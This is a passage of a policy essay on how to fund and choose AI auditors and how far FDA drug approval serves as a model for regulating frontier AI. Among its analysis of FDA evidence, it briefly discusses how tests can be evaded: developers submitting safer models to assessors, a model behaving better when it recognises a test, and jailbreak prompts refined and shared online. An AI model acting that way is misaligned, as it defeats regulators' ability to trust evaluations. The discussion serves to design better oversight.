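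An AI developer could also deceive its assessor as PIP deceived its certifier, by submitting a model with stronger safeguards than the one it sells or by changing the model after the assessment. An assessor who can reach the model only through the developer's service would struggle to notice.

### Other ways to choose and pay AI auditors

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit run a pooled fund that selects and pays the assessors. Companies would not choose or directly pay their assessors, which copies two parts of the Gujarat reform. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy on the industry could pay for a large expansion of auditing. If contributions are voluntary, the biggest developers can threaten to withdraw them, so the fund would depend on the same companies the auditors depended on. A compulsory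 levy would avoid this, but it needs a law.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would oversee AI audit firms, accredit them against minimum standards, fund audits through an industry fee and assign auditors. This proposal comes closest to the Gujarat package, and it would stop developers from choosing lenient auditors.

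The proposal's weak point is that developers would opt in to the fee structure. Plants in the treatment group could not refuse the auditor they were assigned, but a developer that expects a bad result could stay out. The proposal also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. That is a reason to use private auditors, but the government would directly oversee the clearinghouse, so it could be subject to partisan influence too.

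Random assignment is also harder when auditors aren't interchangeable. In Gujarat, dozens of firms filled in the same standard form. Among AI assessors, Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so a random draw could send the wrong specialists. A clearinghouse could draw a separate team for each kind of risk if the field grew large enough to supply several. It might also have to keep a team with one developer for years, since Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need a lot of time to learn how a client works.

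Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to plans in which developers choose and pay state-licensed verifiers, and would require developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own capital, so it has a reason to want an accurate audit. But it loses only up to the limit of the policy. If Heron's insurer covered $1 billion of a possible $10 billion harm, it would have no financial reason to care about the other $9 billion. Insurers have also been asking governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want those requests settled quickly. Auditors paid by insurers could also be biased, since the rating agencies paid by investors leaned towards what investors wanted.

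A state institute doesn't depend on clients, and with the right law it can require companies to give it access. Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which makes it larger than the main non-profit assessors. Stein (2024) compared nine audit regimes in other industries and found that the best division of work between public and private auditors depends heavily on the industry. Public funding removes the commercial conflict of interest, but a government that wants its national companies to win may also be reluctant to hear bad news about them.

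In an appendix on payment, Brundage and colleagues list most of these options, along with payment by businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend any payment model because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform. This is honest, but if nobody specifies another arrangement before the White House pledge falls due, the six developers will choose and pay their auditors themselves. Audit firms that come to depend on those fees will have reasons to resist a later change.

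Some safeguards leave the payment alone and regulate the auditors:

- **Accreditation** can keep out people who lack the skills. A California bill would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details, take reports of misconduct and keep those reports for ten years after an auditor left the register, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Gujarat's certified auditors are a reminder that qualified people can still file false reports.
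- **Cooling-off periods** would make people wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, and that a lead outside investigator of an incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A waiting period would address the job move but not the marriage. It would also be expensive in a field where, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, only a few hundred people do this work full-time.
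- **An inspector of auditors**, modelled on the PCAOB, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. Brundage and colleagues want one, and NTIA's *Financial Assurance* lists similar boards among the ideas it drew from public comments. The evidence from accounting is encouraging, but such a body needs lasting political support. The PCAOB's acting chair was having to defend it in December 2025, as CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025) describes, and Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* reports that it was revising its new quality rules for auditors before they had taken effect.

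### Re-checks need something to measure

The researchers in Gujarat could pay auditors for accuracy because they could calculate it. For each pollutant, they subtracted the re-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided by the standard deviation of the re-checks. They averaged the results into one score for water and one for air, then averaged the two. A score of zero meant the auditor and the re-checkers agreed, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution. The method works because people agree on what a milligram of soot per cubic metre is, and both teams used the same procedures.

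AI safety has no such unit. Suppose one assessor gets 12 useful answers about the virus out of Heron in 1,000 attempts, and a second assessor gets 60. The first may have been lenient, or the second may have written better prompts. Neither figure measures the model's true danger. A bonus for agreeing with the re-check could make assessments worse, because both assessors could earn it by using the same weak test.

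Lenient auditing is also harder to detect when there are few audits. Hundreds of readings bunched just under the limit, which showed Duflo and colleagues that auditors were inventing results. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an auditor could be lenient for years before a pattern emerged.

Some parts of an AI audit have answers that a second team can check, such as whether Heron's filter ran or whether the developer released the same version the auditor tested. An inspector can also read the auditor's files and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, as the PCAOB does. The inspector doesn't need to know the right answer, but does need agreed standards for what counts as enough evidence, which accountants have spent decades writing for financial audits.

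Duflo and colleagues mention another option from economic theory, in which whoever hires the auditor secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. This would be awkward in a factory, where re-checks were a good substitute. For AI, it may be more practical than re-checks, because researchers can plant a flaw in a model and know exactly what an auditor should find. An accreditation body could use such tests to decide which auditors to license, but they would only measure how well auditors find the kinds of flaws that someone has thought to plant.

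## How drug approval works and what its record shows

The engineers in Gujarat checked an auditor's work by measuring the same chimney again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can rarely repeat a drug trial, because that could take years and need hundreds more patients. Instead, it makes the company commit to its methods before a trial begins, collects the raw data afterwards and redoes the analysis. It can then refuse to let the company sell the drug.

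### One drug's route to the pharmacy

Suppose a company has a molecule, Orvadine, that might treat depression. The company first tests it in the laboratory and on animals, and most molecules never get past this stage. If Orvadine looks reasonably safe and promising, the company files an Investigational New Drug application, which asks the FDA for permission to test it on people (National Academies report on drug safety). The FDA's review takes 30 days (FDA Law Blog). An ethics board must also approve each trial.

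Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test whether the drug is safe and works in patients. The FDA says a Phase III study typically involves several hundred to about 3,000 people. In most Phase III trials, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which until the trial ends. The company has to report serious side effects during the trial.

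The company must also register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application, and specify in advance exactly how it will collect and analyse the data. For Orvadine, it might name patients' scores on a depression questionnaire after eight weeks as the primary outcome. If those scores are no better than with the placebo, the company can't point to improved sleep instead and call the trial a success.

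Companies have traditionally needed at least two well-controlled trials for approval, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. The application contains all the animal and human data, the company's analyses, and details of how the body handles the drug and how the factory makes it. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review.

If the FDA accepts an application for review, the review team has 6 to 10 months to reach a decision. A medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal data, and supervisors check their work. The statisticians run their own analyses of the raw data. Inspectors visit clinics that ran the trials to look for fabricated or missing results. Other inspectors visit the factory and, according to an archived FDA handbook, compare the company's practices with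 the statements in its application.

The FDA then either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter" listing what is wrong. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* covers 302 applications for new drugs between 2000 and 2012. The FDA turned down half of them the first time and later approved 71 of those 151. When it approves a drug, the FDA also approves the label, which gives the drug's approved uses, doses and risks. The most serious risks go in a boxed warning at the top.

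After approval, the company must send the FDA reports of adverse events, meaning harm that patients suffer while taking the drug. The FDA can require further trials, known as Phase IV, and can change the label or take the drug off the market.

The company therefore runs the tests, much as AI developers do. It also pays fees that fund a large part of the review, but it can't take its application to a more lenient reviewer. The FDA sees the protocols, the raw data, the factory and the trial sites, although Carpenter and Ezell point out that a company may have trial records that the regulator lacks. The FDA can keep Orvadine off the market without proving that it is dangerous, because the company must show that it is safe and works.

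### How the FDA got its powers

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The company hadn't tested the mixture for safety, and no law required it to. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the company could normally start selling the drug.

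In September 1960, the FDA received an application for thalidomide, a German sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor who had just joined the agency, thought the evidence was poor. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. After reading a report of nerve damage in British patients, she also asked the company to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

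Kelsey and a few colleagues were still refusing to approve thalidomide in November 1961, though more than 20 countries allowed it, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. By then doctors in Germany had linked it to severe birth defects, and its maker withdrew it there. The O'Neill Institute counts at least 10,000 children worldwide born with such defects. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports more than 2,500 cases in Germany and 17 in the United States, where the company seeking approval had given doctors free tablets for what it called research.

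Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market because the company hadn't produced good enough evidence. She didn't discover the birth defects, and her first objections had nothing to do with them. An outside reviewer who had to prove harm before stopping a product would probably have let the drug through.

The thalidomide scandal helped Congress pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendment in October 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA had to approve a new drug before it could be sold, whereas previously it only had to not object. The law also required companies to report adverse reactions and obtain consent from people in trials. The efficacy rule did not address the problem with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating overpriced and useless drugs before the scandal, which gave his bill the support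 it had lacked.

By the 1980s the loudest complaint about the FDA was that it took too long to review drugs. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies agreed to pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and the FDA accepted deadlines in return. In 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA planned to spend on reviewing new drugs.

Congress has to renew the user-fee programme every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) objects that the agency must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees, which could give them leverage over it. Any such leverage would more likely affect how fast the FDA works, or how much evidence it generally requires, than its decision on any one drug.

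### The same trials in the journals and at the FDA

The best evidence that outside review matters comes from antidepressants. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, for 12 drugs it had approved. They searched for a journal article on each trial and compared the article's main result with the FDA's verdict. The trials marked "questionable" in the table mostly failed on the primary outcome but did better on several other outcomes.

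| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published with the same verdict | Published as positive instead | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 published articles, 48 (94%) reported positive results, but the FDA judged 51% of the full set of trials to be positive. The drugs also looked more effective in the articles, where patients taking them improved by 0.41 standard deviations more than patients on a placebo, compared with 0.31 in the FDA's data.

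Most of the distortion came from unpublished trials. The 11 articles that presented a disappointing trial as positive emphasised a different result from the one in the protocol, and nine of them left out the failed primary outcome altogether. Switching outcomes makes it easy to report a positive result. If researchers measure a useless drug's effects in ten unrelated ways, there is about a 40% chance that at least one measure will pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by luck.

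The comparison is unusually clean because the drugs, patients and trials were the same in both versions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that journal editors may have rejected some of the articles, so the comparison doesn't prove that the companies hid the bad results. It also covers only drugs that won approval, so it can't show how many bad drugs the FDA stopped.

Seeing every trial does not make the FDA strict. It approved the antidepressant vilazodone in 2011 after two positive trials and five negative ones. The company had not published any of the negative trials as journal articles. In its defence, three of them tested only lower doses than the positive trials did. But two positive trials were enough for approval, and a company can keep running trials until it has them. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues,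 2022) lists these trials among 30 for four newer antidepressants.

That later study found less distortion. For the newer drugs, journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials that weren't positive, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs, and the exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell by half. In between, journals had begun requiring researchers to register trials in advance, and a 2007 law had required companies to report results publicly. The timing suggests these rules helped, though four drugs are too few to be sure.

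Evidence from the rest of medicine points the same way, though less precisely. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable efficacy results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. Four papers covered harms, and the difference there was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

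Some of this gap may have an innocent explanation, since companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work. But the gap is harder to dismiss because the sponsored studies looked just as sound on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (concealing who gets which treatment). Lundh and colleagues conclude that those checks can't explain the difference. A company can run a trial carefully but compare its drug with a weak rival, or with too low a dose of a rival, and an inspector who only confirms that the staff followed the protocol won't object.

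A newer study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found favourable results in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. It covered only the most cited trials, which probably raises both figures.

### Problems that appear after approval

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them (32%) had a new safety problem serious enough for the FDA to act. The FDA issued 61 new boxed warnings and 59 other safety announcements, but only three drugs were withdrawn. For half of the affected drugs, the first problem emerged more than four years after approval.

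A longer review of the same application wouldn't have revealed many of these problems. Most of the trials behind an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, there is only about a 10% chance that a trial giving it to 1,000 people will include at least one case, and the doctors might well attribute that case to chance. Damage that takes two years to develop won't appear in a six-month trial.

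Downing told Pharmacy Times that the 32% figure shows the FDA takes monitoring drugs after approval seriously, but also that many patients take a drug before its risks become clear. Both points seem right. If a regulator stopped monitoring drugs after approval, its record would look better but more patients would be injured. The three withdrawals suggest that the FDA seldom approves a drug it later has to remove for safety, though they could also mean that it is slow to remove unsafe drugs.

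Drugs approved on less evidence tend to have more safety problems later. In Downing and colleagues' study, problems were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval. This route lets the FDA approve a drug on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of the 52 new cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020 later had some safety action. Most of these actions were additions to the label's ordinary warnings, which Downing and colleagues didn't count, so the two studies' rates aren't comparable.

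#### Approvals just before a deadline

User fees brought deadlines for FDA reviews, and in 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn argued that these deadlines were making drugs less safe. Approvals were 3.4 times as likely in the two months before a deadline as at other times. After the FDA found errors in the data, Carpenter published a correction, described in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later got a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs.

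According to CTV News, the FDA's own count also showed somewhat more withdrawals among the near-deadline drugs, but the difference could have been due to chance. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found the same pattern over a longer period. They suggest that officials rush the last stage of review, which should be spent working out the label and how to manage the drug's risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the link disappeared once they corrected the data and allowed for other differences between the drugs. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so the reply was not fully independent of the agency.

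Downing and colleagues later used different data and found 1.9 times as many safety problems among near-deadline drugs, after adjusting for the type of drug and review. That makes a real association more likely than not. It doesn't show that the deadlines cause the harm, because reviewers have more to argue about when a drug's data are worrying, and so are more likely to use all the time available. In the same study, drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as the rest, presumably because many of them were easy cases.

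#### Studies that companies promise and don't finish

The FDA can approve a drug with questions still open and require the company to answer them later. In *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, Moore and Furberg examined the 20 drugs approved in 2008, for which the FDA had required 85 follow-up commitments. By 2013, companies had fulfilled 26 of them and submitted results for another 8, leaving 51 outstanding.

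Some of these studies would take more than five years in any case. But the drugs that had been tested least were the ones that most needed follow-up. The eight that received expedited review had been given to a median of 104 patients in efficacy trials, compared with 580 for the other twelve.

Companies also have a commercial reason to delay. Before approval, every month of waiting costs a company sales, so it has a reason to answer the FDA's questions quickly. After approval, a new study costs money and can only confirm the label or make it less favorable. The AI Now Institute describes the same drop in the FDA's power once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell mention, however, that a company with more drugs in development will want to stay on good terms with the FDA, which has to approve them. Going by Moore and Furberg's numbers, this incentive doesn't seem to be enough to get the studies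 done on time.

### The cost of caution

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the classic attack on the 1962 law. He used the years before the law to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it, and compared that with how many they did introduce. The number fell from about 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman found little benefit to offset this. Judging by sales, he thought doctors had been fairly quick to drop useless drugs even before the law. He estimated that the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10% tax on all their spending on medicines.

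Peltzman's critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that it fell in other countries too. In 1978 Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules at the time. Research productivity fell in both countries, but more in the United States. The effect Peltzman described may therefore be real, but it would be smaller than his comparison implied.

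Counting new drugs also gives a useless drug the same weight as a breakthrough. After 1962 the FDA reviewed drugs that had reached the market on evidence of safety alone, and found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many of the drugs that the law kept out were presumably ineffective too.

Peltzman's view of doctors is also hard to reconcile with the antidepressant trials. Depression often lifts by itself, so a doctor who sees a patient recover can't easily tell whether the drug was the cause. A doctor who checked the journals would have found the drugs' effect exaggerated by about a third. Peltzman was writing decades earlier about all kinds of medicine, and doctors can judge a painkiller far better than an antidepressant. Still, we have data on this question only because companies were required to run proper trials.

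The argument that drug approval causes delay may be stronger than the argument about the number of drugs. The best-known example of delay is the late arrival of beta blockers in the United States. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that critics from the 1970s to the 1990s complained less about the drugs the FDA rejected than about how long it took to approve other drugs.

User fees, and the review deadlines that came with them, gave those critics much of what they wanted. In 2008 Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had cost no more than 56,000 years, even on extreme assumptions. The estimate of losses covers only drugs that later left the market, so it omits harm from drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning. But the gap is wide enough that the deadlines could have been worthwhile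 even if they made approved drugs somewhat less safe.

Faster reviews can save only a limited amount of time, though, because the FDA's own review usually takes less than a year. The standard-review drugs in Moore and Furberg's study took a median of 7.5 years from the start of clinical development to approval. Carpenter and Ezell likewise say that the system's main financial cost is the trials companies have to run, not the FDA's final decision. Getting drugs approved much sooner would therefore require accepting fewer or smaller trials.

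The FDA has recently moved to speed up drug approval. In June 2025 it announced vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities, with a target review time of one to two months. In February 2026 its leaders wrote that one well-controlled trial, with supporting evidence, would become the default instead of two. According to FDA Law Blog, the agency is also looking for ways to shorten the steps before the first human trial without lowering the safety standard. In the same period it lost thousands of staff to government job cuts and began publishing its complete response letters, which it had mostly kept confidential.

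It is too early to know how these changes have affected safety. If problems take as long to emerge as they did for drugs approved in the 2000s, the first reliable figures will arrive around 2030. Requiring one trial instead of two predictably makes useless drugs more likely to pass the trial stage. If each trial has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring such a drug, the drug will pass two independent trials about once in 1,600 attempts, and a single trial once in 40. The supporting evidence would have to screen out the additional useless drugs.

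### No country without a regulator

It is hard to measure how many lives drug approval has saved. Carpenter and Ezell count dozens of national and regional regulators that now approve drugs in much the same way, so there are no similar countries without a regulator to use as a comparison. Comparing the United States before and after 1962 doesn't isolate the effect of approval either, because controlled trials and pharmacology were improving at the same time, partly for reasons unrelated to the FDA.

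Thalidomide is the closest case to an experiment, because one country held back a drug that more than 20 others allowed. But it is a single drug, remembered because the result was so extreme. A comparison based on beta blockers would make the cautious country look worse.

Even a complete list of the FDA's decisions would not show its full effect, because companies never submit some drugs for approval. Some companies drop a doubtful drug because they expect the FDA to refuse it, and others never start work on a good one because the trials would cost too much.

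## Where the drug analogy holds and where it fails for AI

Many people want something like drug approval for AI, though nobody can say how many lives drug approval has saved. In testimony to the US Senate in 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities". Several later proposals describe what such an agency might do.

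### What the proposals borrow

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, was the most thorough early proposal. They borrow less from drug approval than from the FDA's rules for Class III medical devices, the agency's highest-risk category. They argue that an approval gate works best once a risk is identifiable but before it can spread, so for AI they put the gate just before a developer makes a model widely available. The developer would have to show that the model was safe, using outside audits as well as its own tests. A company that wanted to use the model somewhere critical, such as an energy system, would need a second approval from that sector's regulator. Because there were no agreed standards for a safe model, early approvals would rely on disclosure and exploratory testing, and fixed pass marks would come later.

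The AI Now Institute, which held a workshop for drug and AI experts, takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It is most interested in how the FDA gets companies to produce information. It thinks approval suits finished applications better than general-purpose models, because nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model. For those models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system.

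Whether a regulator should check the model itself or a particular use of it depends on the harm. If an employer uses Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, to sort job applicants, a regulator can best check for bias in that particular use. But a criminal who wants Heron's help with a virus won't ask a regulator to approve the plan, so only a check on the model itself could prevent that. Stein and Dunlop divide the checks in much the same way.

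*Certified Safe* (2024) goes further than either. It takes most of its structure from aircraft certification and some principles from drug trials. For any model whose training uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a regulator would have to approve the training run before it began and the finished model before release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a more gradual route, in which companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and might eventually need approval for particular runs.

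### A product that keeps changing

Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that make drug approval workable and ask whether frontier AI meets them. One condition is that the regulator can define the product. Every patient who takes a drug gets the same molecule, so researchers can combine results from thousands of people. An AI model, however, can change after testing. Developers and customers can fine-tune it, or train it further on a small set of examples, which can remove its safeguards. They can also make it more dangerous without altering the model itself by adding scaffolding, which is software that lets the model, for example, use tools or attempt a task many times and keep the best result.

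When the developer controls the changes, this problem looks manageable. A regulator could treat Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards, as two products. For updates to medical devices that use AI, the FDA lets the maker describe in advance which changes it may make and which would trigger a new review. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls this arrangement the standout innovation in the FDA's rules for such devices, but adds that most of these devices are narrow systems whose performance reviewers can still assess. Listing the acceptable changes is much easier for a program that looks for tumours in scans than for Heron.

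Under a route called 510(k), the FDA can clear a medical device because it resembles one already approved. Stein and Dunlop cite reviews that found "predicate creep", in which each device resembles the one before it, but after several generations the devices have drifted away from the use the FDA originally approved. Anthropic made a similar comparison when it assessed Claude Opus 5 partly by reference to Claude Fable 5. One such comparison may be sound, but a long chain of them could go wrong in the same way.

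Open-weight models are a much harder case. Their developers let anyone download the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with the file can remove the safeguards or add tools, and nobody can recall all the copies. A regulator would have to judge everything that other people might turn the model into. It could do some of this by having testers fine-tune the model to see how dangerous it gets, but it couldn't reverse a mistaken approval.

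The regulator also has to set a threshold for which models need approval. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the design of such thresholds for AI as nascent. A vetoed California bill set the threshold at a training cost of $100 million, while *Certified Safe* uses the amount of computation. Either threshold, if fixed, could soon miss new models that are as dangerous as the ones it originally covered. By late 2023, according to *Certified Safe*, a model one-fortieth the size of the best model of 2021 was outperforming it on a standard test of knowledge.

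### Harms that testers can name and measure

Drug reviewers know roughly where to look for trouble. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have good ways to measure liver damage and estimate how often it leads to a transplant or death. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of anything comparable for catastrophic AI risks is perhaps the most important obstacle to drug-style approval.

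Sometimes testers can describe a harm but can't put a probability on it. They can count Heron's useful answers about the virus, but they have no record of past cases from which to estimate how likely 12 useful answers are to cause an epidemic. Testers may not have thought of other harms at all. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists uncertainty about a model's downstream effects among the main difficulties in deciding whether to release it.

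### What a million clean tests would show

Even when testers know exactly which harm to look for, not finding it proves less than one might expect. Suppose a drug causes a serious side effect in a proportion *p* of patients. The chance that one patient avoids it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* patients all avoid it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a trial with no cases, set that chance to 5%:

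(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

If none of the 3,000 patients in a large Phase III trial has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, about 1,000 of every million people who took the drug would have the side effect.

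AI developers can run far more tests than that, but people also use their products far more often. If Heron gets through a million test prompts without a failure, its failure rate could still be 3 in a million. At a billion uses a day, that would mean about 3,000 daily failures.

| Tests with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
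| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. Whether 3,000 failures a day would be acceptable also depends on how serious each failure is. It would hardly matter if Heron got 3,000 dates wrong, but one working recipe for a virus could be a disaster.

The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. This holds fairly well for side effects, because patients don't seek them out. But some of Heron's users will look for ways to make it fail. Suppose one prompt in ten million gets past its filter. A million random test prompts would miss the problem about 90% of the time. An attacker, however, can see which attempts come close, adjust them, and reuse or share whatever works. Once a working prompt is online, the failure rate among people who want help with a virus could go from almost zero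 to almost 100%, even though the model hasn't changed.

If Heron changes, the million clean results apply to an earlier version. Testers can repeat the tests much more cheaply than researchers can repeat a drug trial. But if Heron behaves better when it recognises a test, the results could be misleading no matter how many tests they run.

For deliberate misuse, it makes more sense to have skilled people search for failures and report how much time and expertise they needed. That gives a regulator some idea of who could find the same failures, though a cleverer attacker might find a quicker way.

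### Finding the firms, the tests and the models

A regulator also has to know which companies to regulate. Frontier developers are fairly easy to identify, because training costs so much that there are only a few of them. The many businesses that build products on their models are harder to track. Those businesses make decisions that affect safety, but often lack the expertise and inside information to test the model properly. In drug regulation, doctors and insurers provide a further check, because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug they don't trust. The AI Now Institute calls them a second line of defence, and AI has little comparable to it.

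Testing is easier to hide in AI than in medicine. A drug trial involves hospitals, ethics boards and often hundreds of patients, so a company would struggle to run one in secret. An AI developer can run a test overnight on its own computers, then change the prompts and run it again without telling anyone outside about the first attempt. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with banking, where US government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

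*Certified Safe* compares a developer that gets approval for one model and releases another to Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations until August 2015, when an employee defied instructions and told them the truth. The employee's disclosure is a good argument for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, which *Certified Safe* also recommends.

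Large training runs are harder to hide, because they need enormous data centres whose owners could report them. *Certified Safe* grades the obstacles to approval as "shallow", "deep" or, if the evidence is unclear, "blurry". It rates secret training as shallow but secret deployment, including use inside the company, as deep.

A serious weakness of the drug analogy is that AI models can be dangerous before they are released. A drug that never goes on sale is unlikely to hurt anyone outside its trials, so a regulator can limit most of the danger by controlling sales. But a developer may already be using an unreleased model internally to do research or write code, and hackers may be able to steal it.

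Drug law has a partial answer, because companies also need permission before they test a drug on people. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar approval before training, but at that point the regulator could only review a forecast of what the model will be able to do. Requiring approval after training but before internal use would let the regulator test the model itself. Enforcing that requirement would probably take inspectors inside the company or employees willing to report violations.

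Enforcement is also harder across borders. When the United States refused to approve thalidomide, it protected most American families whatever other countries did. Refusing to approve Heron would achieve less if a foreign developer released a similar model, because a virus someone made abroad could still reach America. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement matters far more for AI than for drugs. They also warn that developers might move to countries with weaker rules. With drugs, though, Europe started with looser standards than the United States and moved towards the American ones.

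### The parts that transfer best

Some features of drug approval, such as registering tests in advance, would be useful for AI even if nobody could list every possible harm. Heron's developer would tell the regulator which tests it planned to run, how hard the testers would try to get past the safeguards, and how many useful answers about the virus would count as a failure. It couldn't then leave out a bad result or switch to a more flattering measure, as happened with many of the antidepressant trials. Testers could still explore other ideas, as long as they reported those results separately.

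Access to raw data should transfer well too. An AI reviewer could redo the developer's analysis from full test transcripts, as FDA statisticians do with trial data. With access to the model, the reviewer could also repeat the tests. *Certified Safe* suggests that the regulator repeat a sample of tests without telling the developer which ones, much like the re-checks in Gujarat, and also build its own private set of tests.

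Drug companies test a drug on small groups before large ones, and AI developers could likewise release models in stages. Stein and Dunlop suggest starting with a small group such as vetted researchers. Staged release is a good way to discover accidents and unexpected behaviour. It reveals less about misuse, since vetted researchers are unlikely to behave like criminals, and it doesn't help once a developer has published a model's weights.

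Adverse event reporting could work better for some AI models than it does for drugs, because a developer that runs its own service may have a record of what people asked and how the model answered. Deciding what to report is harder. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that without clear indicators, developers could claim ignorance and underreport, but nobody can list every possible harm in advance. British medical device regulators deal with this by publishing examples of indirect harms and their causes. Patients who feel ill after taking a new pill may suspect the pill, but even a good reporting system for AI would miss some harms that victims have no reason to connect to a model, such as infection with a virus that the model helped someone create.

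Developers could adopt all these practices voluntarily, but they would have a much stronger reason to follow them properly if they couldn't sell a model otherwise. The AI Now Institute cites Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. The institute adds that fines are a weak substitute because large technology companies can budget for them.

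Kapczynski's point partly answers the objection that AI risks are too poorly understood for an approval process. If approval required good measurements, developers would put more effort into inventing them. But the requirement can't guarantee that good measurements exist, and without them developers may produce impressive evidence about the wrong things.

The AI Now Institute also wants developers to provide evidence of a model's benefits, as drug companies do, so that regulators can weigh them against the risks. This would be difficult for general-purpose models, whose developers rarely make specific, testable claims. Still, this evidence might discourage a regulator from blocking useful models just to avoid blame.

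### The case against an FDA for AI

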